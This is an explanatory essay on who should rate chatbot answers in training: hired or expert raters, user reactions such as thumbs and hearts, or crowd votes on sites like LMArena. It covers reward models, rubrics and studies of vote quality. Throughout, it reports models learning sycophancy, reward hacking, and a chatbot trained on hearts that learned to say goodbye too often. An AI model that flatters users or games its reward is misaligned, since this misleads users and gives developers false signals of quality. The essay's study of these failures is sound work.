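# The case for expert raters over user and crowd approval in training chatbots

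## How human ratings train a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. At this stage it may ignore instructions or make up answers, so developers put it through a second phase, post-training, in which they reward some answers over others. Part of that reward is based on human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly.

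People disagree about who the raters should be. They can be users who tap a thumbs-up, visitors who vote on a public website, or workers hired and instructed to rate answers. Data-labeling firms, which recruit such workers for AI developers, argue for using hired workers. Surge AI, one of these firms, attacks LMArena (renamed Arena in 2026), a site where visitors enter a prompt, see two answers and vote for the better one. Surge AI complains that the voters are unpaid and uncontrolled, that they skim for a couple of seconds, and that nobody removes them for repeatedly missing fabricated facts. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in LMArena, suggests in *Beyond Leaderboards* that the best test of a model may be to let millions of users try it and vote, and describes expert-only benchmarks as no longer enough. Both companies have a financial interest in the answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues,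 who are academic and industry researchers, hold that large-scale evaluation by users can give a valuable signal if the organizers run it properly.

Much of this debate is about leaderboards, which rank finished models. It also matters for training, because developers tune their models to climb the rankings and because the same user choices can be used for both. When a company shows users two answers side by side, it may train on their choices or only use them to compare models.

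### From a verdict to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, hired labelers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the language model to imitate them. Second, labelers rank several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts those rankings. Third, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because otherwise it tends toward reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

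In that last step of training, the reward model scores every answer the chatbot writes, in place of the human raters, so whatever it learned from them, good or bad, affects every score it gives.

Raters compare answers because judging is easier than writing, and because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, gives the standard way of turning comparisons into scores, the Bradley-Terry model:

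P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number z into a probability. A gap r_A − r_B of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of −2 gives about 12%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

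The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, the answer's score r. For each comparison in the training data, the developer computes the loss, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss is small if the answer the rater chose scores much higher than the other, and large if the scores are the wrong way round. Over many verdicts on the same pair, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a rater chooses A equals p, the share of raters who chose A. The reward model therefore learns a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

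In a hypothetical example, a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees and compliments the user on a fascinating fact, while the other correctly says that the wall isn't visible. If 60% of voters prefer the flattering answer, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favor of the falsehood. If 90% of careful raters, who look the claim up, prefer the true answer, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 in favor of the true answer.

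Collecting more votes doesn't rescue the first group. With 25 voters, the true answer would still win a majority about 15% of the time, by luck. With 10,000 voters it would practically never win. More votes remove random noise, and what they leave behind is the voters' shared bias, now measured very precisely. Only verdicts from people without that bias can offset it. In this example, if a fifth of the pooled verdicts came from the careful raters, the pool would split evenly and the gap would vanish. (The 90% is of course an assumption. Whether real paid raters are that careful is something experiments have to settle.)

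The final training step can then enlarge a modest bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how this happens for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer about the Great Wall. With the voters' gap of 0.41 and β = 1, it ends up flattering the user 60% of the time, which matches the voters' preference. With β = 5, the figure is about 88%. Developers also use reward models in a cruder way, by drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With four draws, the chatbot gives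 the flattering answer about 94% of the time, since it gives the true one only if all four draws are true. The size of the gap makes no difference with this method, so a 51% majority would have the same effect as a 99% one.

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data in their proofs, so noise cannot explain the sycophancy. They measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds by which raters favor an agreeing answer over a correcting one, which is the gap in the example. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' preferences and that average is above zero, light optimization makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

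Researchers also checked how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. For factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the rest, the correcting replies scored higher, and selecting more strongly for reward made the chatbot less sycophantic. Training on human preferences therefore increases flattery only where the learned reward is higher for flattering replies, which depends largely on the raters' verdicts.

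### Where the verdicts come from

Developers have four main sources of human judgement. The cheapest is the in-product signal, which is anything a user does that the developer treats as a verdict, such as giving a thumbs-up, leaving a heart reaction or continuing the chat. It comes from the one person who knows what the question was for. It usually concerns a single answer with no alternative to compare, so it doesn't fit directly into the pairwise formula, though other training methods can use it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's final behavior. In April 2025 the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals in a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy.

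Crowd votes are comparisons made by unpaid, unselected visitors to a site like LMArena. The site uses the same Bradley-Terry model to combine these votes into scores for whole chatbots.

Users and voters judge answers to their own questions, while paid raters usually don't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because a person who holds a false belief will both put it in the prompt and reward the answer that agrees with it. A separate rater might share the belief, but is less likely to. The conjecture seems plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

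A trained rater is someone a developer or vendor has hired, screened and instructed, but who needn't know the subject. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field, like a physician grading medical answers. Arguments for "quality" data can easily confuse the two. A careful generalist can notice that an answer ignored half of the request, or look up a date, but may well approve a fluent answer with the wrong drug dose in it. Evidence that trained raters help therefore does not by itself show that domain experts help more, or that they are worth their higher price.

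*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset published by the chip company NVIDIA, contains judgments from both ordinary and expert raters on about 40,000 pairs of answers. The vendor, Scale AI, supplied ordinary trained raters for general prompts, raters with a relevant degree for science and mathematics, and raters with work experience in software engineering for code. Agreement among raters was almost identical across the three pools, at 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

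These figures don't show that the degrees made no difference. Each pool judged only its own kind of prompt, so nobody knows how the generalists would have done on the science questions. Wang and colleagues also filtered the verdicts before computing agreement. They gathered three to five per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart, which nearly guarantees high agreement. A real test of expertise would have both pools judge the same answers, with some independent way of knowing who was right.

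Developers still pay people to compare chatbot responses. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Developers can now check many mathematics and programming answers automatically, so they use human comparisons mostly for work without a checkable answer, such as stories or explanations. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, although the balance between human and AI verdicts is not public.

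### The InstructGPT labelers

The paper by Ouyang and colleagues, though old, is still the best public account of how a developer picks and manages trained raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test. They flagged sensitive content, such as toxic or political text, and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own flags and rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 on writing, but made the final selection by judgement.

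Two of the screening's four parts measured how closely a candidate's judgments matched those of OpenAI's staff, so the screening favored people who already agreed with the researchers. None of the four parts tested professional knowledge.

The contractors went through onboarding, worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the group small partly to make that contact possible. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Customers trying out OpenAI's models wrote roughly four fifths of them, and labelers wrote the rest.

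Most of the prompts came from users, but labelers judged the responses and had to guess what a stranger had wanted. The instructions told them to infer the user's intent and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers could guess wrong. Separating the person who asks from the person who judges creates this risk, even if it also reduces flattery. Labelers were also told to generally skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. That was sensible, but it removed many of the cases in which a domain expert would have mattered, so InstructGPT is weak evidence for or against expert raters.

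The labelers' written guideline changed between training and testing. They put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because the researchers cared most about those, though the researchers had left the hard design decisions about refusing requests for later.

Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the unadapted model of the same size, 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. They preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version trained only on the labelers' written answers, which is a better estimate of what the rankings added. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks like summarization (21% against 41%). The experiment supports training on instructed raters' comparisons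 over not doing so, but it doesn't show how users' own verdicts would have compared, because OpenAI trained no rival model on thumbs-ups or public votes.

Screening did not visibly raise agreement among labelers. Screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Screening may still have achieved its aim of finding labelers who were sensitive to harmful content. Agreement is also an imperfect guide to quality, because people who share a misconception agree with each other. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group, so the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it.

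Instructions can also give raters a shared bias. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned that preference. Forty careful people following the same guideline will tend to err in the same direction, and hiring forty more would not help, just as extra votes don't help in the Great Wall example.

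To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so the data rarely shows where a second labeler would have disagreed. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to these labelers' preferences and to their own, since they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room. They do not claim that either group is the right source of preferences.

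## What user reactions and crowd votes reward

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of about 40 contractors, who may have little in common with the millions of people who use a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) give this as the reason to learn from users directly. They argue that the usual method serves preferences that researchers have defined, on the assumption that hired annotators want what users want.

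### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a message to leave a heart. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because people who left more hearts were more likely to come back. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-ups was 5%. People who already like the chatbot may both leave more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users stay. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples and raised the share to 10%. They used it to train a model that predicts how likely an answer is to get a heart.

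A heart reaction rates a single answer rather than comparing two. To test how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and trained a model on the rest as yes-or-no examples. This model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs, so the format of user feedback isn't much of an obstacle.

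The heart predictor also forecast user reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta saw when it tested those versions on users. The researchers then used the predictor as a reward alongside two reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' judgments. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three resulting chatbots answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

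| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised hearts from about 10 to about 13 per 10,000 messages. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they achieved this "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both got worse by their figures. They describe the loss of helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage means little because a reward score has no natural zero. If the scores follow the pairwise formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answers about 56% of the time.

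A supporter of user feedback could reply that the helpfulness score comes from annotators, whose standard is the one in dispute. If users and annotators want different things, training a chatbot to please users will lower its helpfulness score.

Training a chatbot on heart reactions can also make it too quick to say goodbye. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts therefore learned to end chats, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said goodbye repeatedly. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

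The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward refusals, and it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably only useful for improving tone and style, though they had introduced it as a way to learn what users want.

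### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI says the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary reward consisted of or give results for the same update without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed.

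According to the account, OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch generally looked good, and people in A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one, seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guideline for its models, very well. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

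The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the flattery because, like the new reward, they relied on whether users liked the answers. The testers applied a different standard and noticed something wrong. This supports the case for expert judgment only modestly, because the testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. The offline evaluations didn't depend on users' approval but still missed the flattery, since OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

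Chatbots also pick up flattery from other parts of their training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. Some forms were already common in the base models, and others rose sharply when the models learned to imitate example answers. Later preference training added little or no sycophancy on tests of social flattery. A developer who removed user approval from the reward would therefore still see some sycophancy.

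### A smaller role for user signals

Meta has since described a system that gives user reactions only a supporting role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies. The team also trained models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. It relied less on these signals because they stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, while it could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons.

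Nie and colleagues found four biases in the user signals:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the predictor favors long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, when people are exchanging thanks and good-nights, so the predictor rewards flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities, so the predictor can score a reply by recognizing, say, a romantic role-play, without judging the reply itself.
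- A thumbs-up may reflect how the earlier conversation went more than the quality of the latest reply.

An annotator who compares two replies to the same conversation largely avoids the last two problems, because the activity and the history are the same for both. Users who choose between two answers side by side have the same advantage, since it comes from the comparison rather than from training or pay.

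The team used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, then trained the chatbot to imitate the best ones. It did not use these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot would learn to exploit their biases. Ranking can still let in some bias, but the candidates come from existing models and the annotators' preferences also count, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the chatbot toward whatever scores higher.

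Meta's goal was engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much, and the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Hiring them gave Meta a more controllable way to pursue that goal than relying on clicks. None of this shows that trained annotators make a chatbot more truthful.

Nie and colleagues also cite version 12's failure as a reason not to optimize user signals directly, but that version had overfitted a preference model, which learns from annotators' comparisons. A preference model trained on real users' conversations rated version 12's replies better than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. One trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and depth of engagement fell by 2.9% when Meta released version 12. The failure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of optimizing thumbs ratings. If anything, it shows that a chatbot can also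 learn to exploit a reward built on trained raters' judgments.

User signals still seem useful for comparing whole models. In a small study by the same team, predicted thumbs-ups and continuations largely agreed with the annotators' preference model about which versions were better. User signals can also point developers to failures. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

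How much a model can learn from a user's reaction depends on what the user can see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on tasks that simulated users had seemed happy with. In a shopping task, the user knew whether the purchase was right. With a careful method for interpreting reactions, four of five models performed nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on true outcomes, although they declined later. In another set of tasks, customers saw only the conversation and couldn't tell whether the agent had done what they asked. Of the examples the model learned from there, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The method had interpreted the thanks correctly, but the customers didn't know that anything was wrong. Chatbot users can quickly find out whether code works by running it, but they may never find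 out that a confident answer about a drug was false.

### How good are crowd votes?

Crowd votes avoid some of these problems because they are comparisons. LMArena's visitors can pick one of two answers, vote for a tie, or vote that "both are bad". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site reveals the models' names only after visitors vote, so a model's reputation can't influence their choice.

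Surge AI reviewed 500 crowd votes on chatbot answers and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly said that they differ. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area (117 square inches against about 64).

The 52% disagreement rate is very hard to interpret because Surge AI doesn't say who judged the votes, how it selected them or how it counted ties. If it left out ties, its reviewers agreed with the voters slightly less often than they would have by chance. If it counted all four options, two careful people could easily disagree about half the time, for example because one chose a tie where the other saw a small advantage. Surge AI also sells the kind of rating it recommends. Its examples show that voters sometimes reward plain errors, but the 52% is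 not a usable estimate of how often they do.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a check in which graduate students at Berkeley rejudged 160 comparisons that the site's users had voted on. The students didn't know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, looking up facts online. They agreed with the voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. The paper attributes most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while the two students did so 87% and 89% of the time, so the voters' errors made the stronger model's lead look smaller but didn't reverse it.

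These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because today's models are much stronger and their mistakes are harder to spot. The paper calls the students experts, but they worked as careful generalists with a search engine. The comparison is therefore evidence for taking more care, but it provides little evidence about the value of professional knowledge.

Later tests gave mixed results:

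- In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers chatbots that search the web, experts agreed with users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, leaving out ties. Chance would give 50%.
- In *BigCodeArena* (2025), where people could run the code they were judging, two experienced programmers agreed with 80% and 86% of the votes. They agreed with each other 83% of the time.
- In *SciArena* (2025), where the voters came from the research community, reviewers judged 9% of 133 votes to be wrong and another 17% to be debatable. The reviewers were the paper's own authors, and they only asked whether each vote was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass.

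The tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the good result for code fits Kongsilp's finding that feedback is more reliable when people can see the outcome.

Voters also struggle to choose when both answers look good. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and getting two long answers that broadly agreed but emphasized different things, and he couldn't tell which was better. A hired generalist might well have had the same trouble, even with more time, while a historian of India might not. This is a reason to hire domain experts rather than generalists, and it gets stronger as models improve.

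### Correcting the votes

Surge AI complains that voters fall for long answers, bold text and emojis. LMArena had already acknowledged that style affects votes and tried to correct for it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the formula behind the ranking:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. The calculation estimates the β and γ values together from the votes, which separates the effect of a model's style from its strength. Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends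 the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI, which supplies hired raters, also runs a ranking based on users' choices, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar corrections for length, formatting and loading time.

A long answer may be long because it is more complete, in which case the correction also removes some of the quality, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tried a more extensive correction on about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. A typical difference in the amount of bold text (one standard deviation) went with 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even match into one that the answer with more bold text wins about 53% of the time. The effect is real but small, and hardly supports Surge AI's claim that "formatting beats facts". The full correction moved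 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the corrected ranking didn't clearly match independent tests of the models' abilities any better than the raw one did.

In July 2026, Arena (formerly LMArena) began to measure the accuracy of chatbots' answers directly. It extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from the answers and had AI agents verify them by searching the web. Models that voters liked more were only slightly more accurate on average, and Arena calls voter preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal", or almost unrelated. It now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%.

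This result goes against Surge AI's claim that the leaderboard rewards falsehood, since the relationship was weakly positive. It does confirm the more important complaint that a high rank is weak evidence that a model's answers are true. However, Arena's remedy is to use AI, which it argues is increasingly better than humans at checking facts. If so, the case for paying generalists to look things up weakens too. Arena isn't neutral either, since it reports annualized revenue of $100 million from a business built on these votes.

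### From the ranking into training

In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena's ranking, which showed how the ranking can influence training. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). According to Goedecke, this version gave very long answers full of emojis and ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

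Developers can also test several unreleased versions on the site and release the one that does best. Critics say this inflates scores because the winner may just have been lucky. Arena replies that any developer may do it, and that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale, an 11-point gain means winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. Arena adds that any larger gain must come from real improvements to the model, but that is true only if voters reward the right things. If they like long answers, a developer who keeps choosing their favorite version will end up with a long-winded chatbot, no matter how many new votes Arena collects.

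Votes can also be training data. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained image generators on 5 million of its votes, and one of them reached second place on its live image leaderboard. Since the same kind of voters decide that leaderboard, the result mainly shows that training on votes produces pictures that voters like. For pictures, that may be most of what a developer wants. Arena still combined the votes with a second reward based on rubrics (explicit lists of criteria).

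## How expert judgement is turned into rubrics and rewards

Arena used rubrics to supplement its votes. Data-labeling firms want to go further and base the reward on expert judgement. They argue that experts notice things in an answer that users discover too late or never, and that a developer can write this knowledge down once and reuse it.

### What the firms claim

Surge AI argues that a quick vote records a first impression, when the aim should be an answer the user would still be glad of a month later. Most users can't tell at a glance which medical answer will hold up, but a cardiologist who reads carefully can. Surge AI describes expert judgment as a way to evaluate for the long term "without waiting for it".

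In 2026 the company launched Antidote, a leaderboard based on this idea. Raters grade answers in their own fields, using prompts from their own history, such as one about a bug they were stuck on. They first sent these prompts weeks earlier and often know the outcome. They may spend hours on one response, running code and opening citations. In one case, experts in pharmacology and neuroscience checked an answer about repairing dopamine receptors and found that its links led to real papers unrelated to its claims.

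Antidote's raters judge answers to their own questions, so they needn't guess what a stranger wanted, as InstructGPT's labelers had to. But Antidote relies mostly on inferred long-term outcomes, not measured ones. A programmer who has since fixed the bug can tell whether a new answer names the right cause, but someone who asked where to live knows only how the chosen town worked out, not how the others would have. To measure long-term outcomes, Surge AI would have to let people act on the answers and ask them again a month later. Its announcement doesn't include the number of raters or how many prompts had a known outcome.

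Experts can also be wrong about which qualities will matter later. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates. Some qualities in the rubric correlated strongly with conversion, while others had almost no correlation with it. Checking outcomes later would reveal this kind of mistake, but reading more carefully would not.

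Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, says the company can pay poets $150 an hour because a model that learns something from them once can apply it for billions of users (Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, recorded in October 2025). He considers a way of scoring answers more valuable than examples of good work, since a model can attempt the same task many times and learn from every score. In Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, he and his co-founder argue that the limit on AI is human expertise, not computing power. Mercor sells that expertise and says its experts earn over $4 million a day in total.

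Foody also gives weight to what users want. The interviewer, Tyler Cowen, mentioned studies in which readers preferred AI-generated poems that people with taste thought were worse. Foody replied that Mercor generally aims for what the power users of AI products would want, and that the labs have to strike the balance. On this view, an expert is partly someone who is good at predicting what users will value.

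In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) argue for explicit criteria more than for experts. They say that reward models trained on preferences need a lot of data and learn to give higher scores for superficial features, such as length. Automatic checks avoid these problems but need a clear right answer. The researchers present rubrics as a middle ground for fields like medicine, where an answer can be partly right in several ways.

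### From an expert to a reward

*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor recruited experts to write rubrics for its test of professional work. Mercor looked for people with suitable experience, such as three years at a top consulting firm, and interviewed them for 30 to 45 minutes. Those who did well took a paid test, writing prompts and rubrics for one to two hours. Unlike the screening of InstructGPT's labelers, this process tested knowledge of the field and skill at writing criteria. In total, 76 bankers, consultants, lawyers and physicians contributed.

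Each expert wrote a task based on their daily work. Once a reviewer had approved the task, the expert wrote a rubric for it, which was also reviewed. The experts started 300 prompts, of which 200 were kept. The average rubric had 29 pass-or-fail criteria. Three language models then checked every criterion, and the result was set by majority vote.

The experts also graded one model's answers themselves, and the AI panel agreed with 89% of their verdicts (94.5% in consulting, but only 84.3% in law). With 29 criteria, they disagreed on about three verdicts per answer. Some of these disagreements may be due to the experts' mistakes, since nobody reviewed their grades.

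APEX scores an answer by the share of criteria it passes. Gunjal and colleagues give a formula that also weights them:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here r is the reward and k is the number of criteria. Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

In a hypothetical example, a patient asks a chatbot how much of a drug to take. A physician writes a rubric that gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for advising a kidney test and 2 for saying when to seek care, and subtracts 4 for inventing a citation. A polished answer that advises the test and says when to seek care, but gets the dose wrong and invents a citation, earns 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 of the 10 available points. A plain answer that gives the correct dose and advises the test earns 5 + 3 = 8.

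Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights in the formula by wording penalties positively. The last criterion would become "avoids inventing citations", with a weight of 4. The polished answer would then score 5/14 ≈ 0.36 and the plain one 12/14 ≈ 0.86. The plain one would still rank higher, but the gap would shrink from 0.7 to 0.5.

During training, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), and an AI grader scores them. The training algorithm makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt, which is an argument for partial credit. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that the model gets right one time in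 ten. If the model makes eight attempts, all eight fail about 43% of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives them all the same score.

A rubric for one question is much narrower than a general guideline such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which has to cover every kind of conversation. A general guideline can require honesty, but someone still has to work out that honesty rules out an invented citation, and the guideline won't contain the correct dose of a drug. A developer can give the guideline to the people who write rubrics, or directly to an AI grader. Gunjal and colleagues found that using the same few generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

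*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, combines the two approaches. An AI judge follows a general guideline on how to write criteria, which ones to put first and which failures never to accept. For each pair of answers, the judge notes how they differ, writes weighted criteria for that pair and compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 to 2. The weighted average determines which answer is better. If the judge keeps making a mistake in some field, an expert can correct the guideline without retraining anything. This improves grading across the whole field, but an expert's error would also affect all of it.

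### What rubrics achieved in training

Several experiments use HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or roughly ten per conversation, which an AI grader checks. Gunjal and colleagues used about 3,500 of these conversations to train a small open model and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared several rewards:

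| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Explicit criteria clearly helped, but the human-written ones did no better than the best AI-written ones, even though they had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test criteria. Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answers as a stand-in for expert guidance, so a physician might contribute as much by supplying a good answer as by writing a rubric. In these runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better overall than the weighted formula.

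He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, tested how well models follow complicated instructions. People wrote all 1,645 test prompts and their rubrics. A typical criterion asks whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes. After training, the share of answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The paper calls the rubric writers experts, but counting hikes requires care rather than professional knowledge, so this is evidence for trained raters. A model also wrote the rubrics used in training, after learning from thousands of human-written examples supplied by Surge AI.

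Surge AI also supplied the training prompts and the test, so part of the gain could come from learning one vendor's style. Scores on two public tests rose from 37.4 to 40.3 and from 89.9 to 90.0, which suggests that only some of the improvement carries over.

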